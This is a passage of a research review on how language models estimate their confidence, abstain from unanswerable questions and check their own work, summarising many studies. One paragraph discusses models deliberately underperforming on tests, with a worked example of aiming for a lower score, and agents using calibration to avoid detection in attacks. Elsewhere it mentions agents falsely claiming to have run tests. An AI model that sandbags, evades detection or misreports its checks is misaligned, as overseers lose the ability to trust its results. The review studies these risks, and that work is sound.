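On obscure facts, by contrast, calibration did not improve in the smaller models. Distillation raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702 in the 32B models, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to where it started. In the 14B models, distillation raised it from 0.625 to 0.719, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.705. Part of the rise could come from differences in which questions were counted, because the calculation leaves out questions that a model declined, and the ordinary models declined more often. But on factual questions that all three versions attempted, distillation still raised ECE in the 32B models, though by less (0.591 to 0.640). DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA. Its ECE was 0.19 lower, and its higher accuracy would account for less than half of that difference.

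### Asking one model to reason for longer

Three other studies varied how much a single model wrote before answering. All three describe longer reasoning as a cause of overconfidence, but their results are more mixed than their titles and abstracts suggest.

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five question sets. OpenAI provides these settings, and the researchers set similar token limits for Claude. On average, both accuracy and calibration improved with effort, although the paper's abstract reports that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On the science test GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence must have risen by about five points, because ECE would have fallen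 by the full 10.8 points if confidence had not changed.

SimpleQA again gave the opposite result, with high effort raising accuracy slightly and ECE much more. Mei and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong at every effort setting. On these questions ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more confident while its answer stays wrong. This alone does not show worse calibration, because a model that becomes more accurate may reasonably become more confident overall, including on questions it still gets wrong.

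Lacombe and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess scientists' confidence labels and varied its thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% at budgets of 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Overestimation of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. A second set used official ratings of how certain it is that a substance or exposure causes cancer. Overestimation there rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, and accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began reasoning.

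These changes are substantial, but they concern how a model judges other people's evidence. The sharpest rises came within the first few hundred tokens, a small part of the range tested. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, it chose the right climate label 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without search. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That is plausible, although some searches may have found the published report that contains the label.

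Hiremath and Hiremath varied effort only through instructions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, write two or three sentences first, work step by step, or try several approaches and check its work. Average confidence in the table below is again accuracy plus the overconfidence gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 |
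| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 |

The model was nearly certain at every setting. Reasoning raised its confidence by about three points and its accuracy by 19 to 28 points, so the gap between them shrank. Accuracy fell and confidence rose slightly only from light to medium reasoning, the one step that fits the paper's title. With 47 questions, that could easily be chance. Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure. Responses that expressed doubt in words instead of a number dropped out of the data, which would make the model look more confident. Hiremath and Hiremath did not test the 70B model with reasoning, so their study cannot show whether size changes the effect.

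### What could reconcile the results

Question type explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. In Zeng and colleagues' smaller models, reasoning training helped on mathematics and science but not on facts. Mei and colleagues found the same division when they varied effort in Claude and o3-mini, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one training method. The division makes sense because a model can find an arithmetic mistake by reworking the problem, but reasoning can't supply the year an artwork was made if the model never learned it. Reasoning may still produce a plausible argument for some year.

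The studies also differ in whether they test the effect of training a model to reason or of having it reason for longer. Zeng and colleagues compared models with different training, while the others compared the same model at different reasoning lengths. Both kinds of result can hold, since training could teach a model to state more sensible confidence while extra length adds little. But this cannot fully explain the results, because extra reasoning had mixed effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were trained to reason, and narrowed the overconfidence gap of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not.

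There is less evidence on the effect of model size. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the Qwen models, was the only reasoning model in its study to improve clearly on obscure facts, but it also knew more of the answers and was trained differently, so size may not explain the improvement. Among the Qwen models, reinforcement learning undid the harm from distillation at 32 billion parameters and barely reduced it at 14 billion, but different organisations trained those two models, one on mathematics and the other on code.

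Zeng and colleagues also looked at the length of reasoning that models chose for themselves. On science questions, accuracy and confidence were both lower when the reasoning was longer, and confidence fell most in DeepSeek-R1. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning raises confidence, which comes from making a model write more about the same question. When a model chooses the length, it writes more on hard questions, and it may be less confident because they are hard. In the smaller models, calibration error rose modestly once the reasoning passed 10,000 tokens, so they may not have lowered their confidence enough at that length.

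### Why reasoning might raise or lower confidence

Reasoning models may be better calibrated because they backtrack. When a model tries one approach, finds a contradiction and starts again, the written record of the failed attempt may lead it to state less confidence at the end. Zeng and colleagues think reinforcement learning improves calibration by encouraging this kind of reflection. They did not test the idea, for instance by deleting the false starts from a solution and asking the model for its confidence again. There is also some evidence against it. In the comparison of 15 small open models described earlier, thinking models expressed doubt far more often, but their certainty matched the strength of their reasoning no better.

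The opposite explanation is that a system becomes more confident in an answer by writing a long argument for it. In Hiremath and Hiremath's simple model of this, the first few words of the reasoning commit the system to a hypothesis, which is right or wrong from the start. Each later word depends on the words before it, so it is more likely to support the hypothesis than to contradict it. The system's stated confidence then reflects how consistent the whole text is. Under these assumptions, confidence rises with length while accuracy stays the same.

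Their data do not fit the assumptions well. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, so the model must often have abandoned its first hypothesis. Their evidence for the idea is a logic question that the model answered wrongly with full confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning, which illustrates the mechanism but does not test it. Mei and colleagues' finding that confidence rose on persistently wrong answers is better evidence. They compare it with an older finding that people given more time to think also become surer of answers they do not change.

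If a model's own reasoning makes it overconfident, having a model critique that reasoning in a new session might help. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, a model had to say when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It inferred 1961 from the two artists' biographies and gave 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The researchers then gave this reasoning to a model in a new session and asked it to find flaws. It described the biographical guesswork as inexact and lowered the confidence to 20%.

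On average, a neutral request to review the reasoning slightly increased ECE, while a request to look for flaws reduced it. The method helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler second look, in which they asked the model in the same conversation how confident it was in its answer. On SimpleQA this raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551, although it lowered the ECE of the ordinary Qwen models. A second look therefore does not reliably help, and what the model is asked to look for seems to matter. The improvement from looking for flaws is also hard to interpret, because that request tends to lower confidence in every answer, which reduces the ECE of any overconfident model whether or not it has found the real mistakes.

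### Predicting success before starting

All the results so far concern confidence in an answer the model has already produced. An agent often needs to know beforehand whether it can do a job, especially if a failed attempt would cost money or break something.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make such predictions. They had a model write 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained an extra output to predict what share would be correct. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the same output scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Transfer to other tasks generally improved with model size, though the predicted probabilities were often badly off.

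Such a predictor might only detect how hard a question is in general, not whether the particular model can answer it. To check, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different text. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions probably depended mostly on general difficulty.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well newer models predict their own success without being trained to do so. Before each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, a model stated the probability that it would succeed. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving the estimate. They ranked the models within the Llama, GPT and Claude families by average score on four capability benchmarks.

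Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail (measured by AUROC). In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at this. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC appeared to rise. But AUROC started low in the Claude family, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models. The improvement may reflect something particular to Anthropic's training, since it did not appear in more capable models from the other two families.

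A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline, or accept and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Before each decision, it saw the results of its earlier jobs. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, and accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

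GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, which was enough to make use of its existing ability to tell the jobs apart. That ability had not improved, since its AUROC did not rise. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of success for jobs it can do and 70% for jobs it cannot. If it accepts every job above 50%, it takes them all and earns nothing, but a cut-off of 75% would earn the maximum.

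Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their stated probabilities. Their losses came mainly from overestimating those probabilities. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but there were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than all the Sonnet models, a cheaper tier.

The third experiment most closely resembles real agent work. Ten model configurations attempted 499 software repairs, each with up to 70 actions such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they went along, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as a model became familiar with the task. These models gained confidence quickly on repairs that would succeed, but they also gained it, more slowly, on repairs that would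 fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

The researchers also expected reasoning models to do better, because they thought reasoning training would reward noticing a wrong turn, but these models did no better than the others, and some did worse. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 was significantly better at separating its successes from its failures after submitting its work than at the first step. At medium reasoning effort, it showed no significant gain. Software repair requires a lot of reasoning, so this result does not fit the rule that reasoning improves confidence estimates on such tasks and harms them on factual ones. A long repair may differ from a mathematics problem because the agent sees many partial successes, such as a file that opens or a test that passes, which are weak evidence that the whole repair will work.

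Better calibration could make some models more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so predicting its failures would help it avoid being caught. Overconfidence can also expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. Suppose a model expects to answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, would really answer 60, and wants to score 45. It deliberately gets wrong half of the questions it expects to get right and scores about 30, which may be low enough for testers to notice. The models in this study, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would probably have missed their target by a detectable margin. The researchers warned that this could change quickly as calibration improves.

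## Declining to answer when no good answer exists

Even a well-calibrated model has to decide what to do with its confidence. A model that is 60% sure of a date can state it, state it with a warning, or say that it does not know. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer when the question has none or the model does not know it. A model can report its confidence accurately and still choose wrongly between answering and abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes under-abstention, such as answering an unanswerable question, from over-abstention, such as withholding a correct answer.

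Sometimes the trouble lies in the question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a dose of 5 mg per kilogram. The amount depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so a useful reply asks for it. They sort questions that call for abstention into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
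|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Outdated facts | What audience score does a series' latest season have now? |
| Subjective matter | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Missing information | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
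| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the tournament? (The user names no team.) |

A small open model, OLMo 7B, replied to the second question that Orwell began the novel in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

### What AbstentionBench found about size

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model declines too often. For three of the datasets, the researchers took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

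Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers could all count. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. But its prompt included whether abstention was appropriate for each question, which may have made every model look somewhat better than it was.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Models rarely declined questions they should have answered. Recall varied by dataset, from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

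Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale does little to improve abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. But accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 70% to 74% across these models, so the comparison can't show abstention falling far behind task skill. In their results for Tülu 3, a family that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1, abstention did improve with size. The 8-billion-parameter version abstained on 51% of unanswerable questions and the 70-billion version on 66%, while accuracy rose from 75% to 79%. The effect of size therefore probably depends on later training.

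### The loss after reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 80% | 43% |

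Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. The paper reports the average, 24 points, as a 24% loss. Relative to the models' starting recall, the loss is about a third. Abstention also got worse on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but it left out the ladder's length. The s1.1 model identified the omission, tried several lengths, and then picked one of the listed options.

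The 24% figure may not apply to reasoning models in general. Both models learned mainly by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of Tülu 3's training, lowered recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 66%, but there is no public version without that training for comparison. The test procedure may also have contributed to the 24% figure. The researchers cut off reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, inserted the words "Final Answer", which could push a model towards giving one.

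Longer reasoning did not improve abstention in s1.1 either. As its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of school mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, abstention recall on science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and it hardly changed on two mathematics sets.

The researchers also used a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's question, to tell models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or rested on a false assumption. Recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction can make a model abstain,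 some of its failures must come from its default habits.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

A model's written reasoning often contains doubts that are missing from its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026). They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems with a defect, such as a missing fact or an impossible condition. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, and allowed them up to 10,000 tokens.

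| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

Within both Qwen families, the larger model abstained more often, which is further evidence that size can help, at least over this narrow range of sizes. The most common failure was that a model kept trying until it ran out of tokens. That wastes computation, but it misleads the user less than an invented answer does.

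To find out whether the models had recognised the defects, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. Depending on the model, they got a correct "I don't know" at least once on 19% to 47% of the problems that had ended in a made-up answer, and on 53% to 85% of those that had run out of tokens. Recognition was inconsistent, though, and in the made-up cases models said "I don't know" at only 6% to 37% of the interruptions on average. The models could also usually explain the defect when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that question reveals that something is wrong.

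Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models. The models therefore had information about the defect that they often didn't use, much like the unused error-correcting ability Tsui found.

The researchers then built a system that inserted an instruction not to guess and ended the reasoning whenever the classifier flagged a problem as unsolvable. On a separate test set, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one to two points. Other researchers try to train models to abstain, as in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks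 in Reasoning Models* (2026).

### Newer models

The models in those two studies are now old, but Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found similar problems in newer ones. They showed models a photograph of a scene and asked them to plan a robot's actions. All 6,069 instructions had a flaw, such as a request for an object that was not there. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 had similar rates, and more reasoning effort made them abstain less.

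Some of these failures matter little. If someone asks for "the wooden block" and there are several, picking one may be acceptable. The six main models abstained only 2.6% of the time on such ambiguous requests. Planning to fetch an absent object is a clearer mistake, and the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was absent.

Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 Mini to abstain when appropriate raised its abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%. But a planner that refused everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the result does not show that the model got better at telling good instructions from bad ones.

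OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the problem one-tenth as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though a comparison of two releases cannot show why.

### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers score tests encourages models to guess, which can lead them to state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess might be right, and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits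 what it doesn't know. A developer who optimises for the score will therefore favour the model that guesses.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

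p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p > t.

Suppose p = 0.6 and t = 0.75. A wrong answer then loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Without a penalty for errors, the expected score would be +0.6.

Kalai and colleagues suggest putting such thresholds into mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing. A tester could then vary t and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right is above t, which they call behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, but it still needs a good estimate of its chances. A model that estimates p at 0.95 when it is really 0.6 will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points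 on average.

The argument explains guessing at obscure facts better than it explains the ladder problem. If no answer can be right, a guess scores no better than abstaining, even under ordinary scoring. Models probably fail on the ladder problem because ordinary tests and training sets consist mostly of solvable problems, on which looking for a defect brings no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly suspect that the rewards used in training bias models towards definite answers. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether a model trained under their scoring would abstain better.

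### Fewer errors without better abstention

Newer models do make fewer factual errors. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, measuring how often new replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. A model may therefore become more factual without reasoning for longer. These conversations are unusually prone to error, so the results do not give error rates for ordinary use. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, this choice of conversations would also favour Astra.

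A model can make fewer errors simply by knowing more. Suppose an old model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. It declines half of the other 400 and gets the rest wrong, making 200 errors. A new model knows 900 answers but declines only 10 of the remaining 100, so it makes 90 errors. Errors have fallen by more than half, even though the new model declines only 10% of the questions it can't answer, down from 50%. Someone who asks mostly about things the new model does not know would get more false answers than before. Extra knowledge also does not help when the user leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, such as a dog's weight.

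*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual test that separates knowledge from willingness to guess. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise declining, which amounts to a threshold of t = 0.5. The test also measures a hallucination rate, which is roughly the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong and declined answers combined. On a late-2026 leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and declined almost every question it could not answer correctly.

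## Checking one's own work and reporting the check truthfully

A model can check its answer before the user sees it. The check helps only if the model rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The user also needs a truthful account of what the model checked, because an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran gives people a reason not to check the work themselves.

### How much a check is worth

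*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much self-verification helps. A model writes many answers to each question, rates them itself and discards those with low ratings. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If 60 of its 100 answers are right, it accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the answers it accepts are right. The table compares this model with one that gets 90 answers right and has the same two acceptance rates.

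| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers kept | 54 | 81 |
| Wrong answers kept | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 77% | 95% |
| Gap | 17 points | 5 points |
| Relative gap | 43% | 53% |

The gap is smaller for the more accurate model because it has fewer errors to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. The less accurate model gained 17 of a possible 40 points, or 43%, and the more accurate one gained 5.3 of a possible 10, or 53%.

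Both models are equally good at checking, but the gap makes the more accurate one look worse at it, and the relative gap makes it look better. If a is the accuracy before filtering, r the share of right answers that the model accepts and w the share of wrong ones, then

relative gap = a(r − w) / (ar + (1 − a)w)

The relative gap rises with accuracy a even if r and w stay the same. It is roughly proportional to a when the verifier is weak, meaning r is only slightly above w.

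The table treats every question as equally hard. The published definition calculates the ratio separately for each question and then averages:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the same verifier filters its answers to both. Filtering removes 53% of the errors on the easy question and 11% on the hard one, which gives a relative gap of 32%. But it removes only about 15% of all errors, because most of them come from the hard question. The two measures also differed in one of Song and colleagues' tests, where filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 72B from 74.6% to 78.1%. That removed about 14% of the model's errors, while the relative gap was 21.8%.

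### What improved with model size

Song and colleagues used only base models so that later training would not confound the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked each answer once. The researchers tried several kinds of check, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 with written reasons, and a knockout tournament between answers. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models when each kept only the answers it had scored 8 or higher.

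| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

The absolute gap shows no clear trend after the smallest models, while the relative gap grows almost steadily. Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable kind of check, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. Their conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves by self-checking is slightly too strong, because Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained 4.6 points when it rated answers by the probability of "Correct", though it gained almost nothing when it had to reason about the answers.

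Between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy roughly doubled and the relative gap grew 2.7-fold. With a verifier this weak, the doubling in accuracy would produce much of that growth even if checking didn't improve. But from 32 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by only four points, which can't explain why the relative gap nearly doubled, so the largest model was probably better at recognising its errors.

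Another experiment, by Song and colleagues, supports this more directly. They had models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families check one another's answers. When the model writing the answers stayed the same, the gap grew with the size of the checker, so larger models catch more of the same errors. When the checker stayed the same and a larger model wrote the answers, the gap shrank. This is partly because a larger model leaves fewer errors to remove, but Song and colleagues also think that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. That would make checking its own work harder for a larger model, even though it is a better checker.

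The benefit also depended on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8%, while smaller models in the family gained nothing. Checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, but even this apparently took more reasoning than the smaller models were capable of. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, presumably because checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it.

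Among models with further training, Song and colleagues also found no trend with size in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5, but they did find it in three Llama-2 chat models. When they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had generated and filtered themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size tested. The answers also became less varied, and the models may have settled on wrong answers that they accepted as correct. The answers did not lose variety when the researchers filtered them with an answer key.

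### Many attempts, each checked many times

A developer can also use more compute for checking without changing the model. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem, judge each solution repeatedly and submit the one with the highest average score. When several solutions scored within five percentage points of the best, the model compared them in pairs. The table also gives the results of submitting the most common answer, which requires no checking, and the published scores of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview.

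| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Best-rated of 200 | o1-preview, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

An ordinary model slightly outperformed a model trained to reason, although each figure comes from a single run and the AIME set is very small. The value of checking is how much more often the best-rated answer is correct than the most common one. On MATH, taking the most common answer produced 34 of the 41 extra correct answers, and checking produced the other 7. On the LiveBench reasoning problems, checking contributed more, producing 22 of the 34 extra correct answers.

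For one AIME problem, only one of the model's 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. In repeated checks, the model judged the correct solution right 98% of the time and solutions that answered 1 right only 36% of the time. So the model could recognise a correct answer that it almost never produced. Another wrong answer, 6, scored 76%, so a few checks might not have reliably distinguished it from the correct one. In the scaling experiments, the researchers ran 50 checks on each solution, or 10,000 per problem.

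Writing more solutions also made the checks more accurate, even though each new wrong solution is another chance to accept an error. Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems with at least one correct solution in the pool, and found that the model picked a correct one more often as the pool grew. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify than one that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning.

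Comparing two solutions that disagree also helped, because models often overlook a mistake unless someone tells them where it is, and the disagreement narrows the search. Rewriting a solution as a formal proof before checking it made errors easier to find too. Zhao and colleagues found that the models of the time were remarkably weak at verification without such help. A model can therefore use a great deal of computation to check answers better, but an ordinary product that reviews its answer once does not get that benefit.

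### Stronger models do not gain more from checking themselves

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The main measure was the share of accepted answers that were right minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them, calculated as in the 60-and-90 example.

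Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and models that solved more problems did not gain more from it. They gained most from checking answers from models in other families. Their verdicts were more accurate overall, but that is weak evidence of better checking, since a model that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are right. The share of wrong answers that a model accepts is more revealing. More capable models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

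The two studies measured different things in different models, which may explain why these results seem to contradict *Mind the Gap*. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew in base models, while Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain, mainly in post-trained models. An absolute gain shrinks as accuracy rises, even if checking stays equally good. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-checking in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models than in the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models.

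They suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If those phrases mark real checks, a small gain from another check doesn't show that the models are poor at self-verification. But the phrases may not mark real checks, since Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite earlier analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer.

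Chen and colleagues followed models during reasoning training, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different products. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 chat models to solve mathematics problems, and regularly asked the models to judge their own solutions to the same kind of problem. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, problem-solving improved and self-verification did not improve with it. (Training on verification itself did improve it.)

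A model's own solutions change during training, so its errors may become harder to detect. Chen and colleagues also gave models of three sizes a fixed set of solutions from another model:

| Parameters | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after training to solve problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Training to solve problems made almost no difference in the smallest model, hurt the middle one and helped the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that, in general, better generation does not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification, but this fits the two smaller models better than the 7B one. In the column before training, larger models also gave better verdicts on the same material, as they did when Song and colleagues had models exchange answers.

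*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) found no steady improvement with parameter count. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Each model then gave a probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of that probability, where 0.5 is chance.

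| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.525 | 26.5% | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 43.9% | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 46.8% | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 52.9% | 0.667 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 0.463 | 40.1% | 0.494 |

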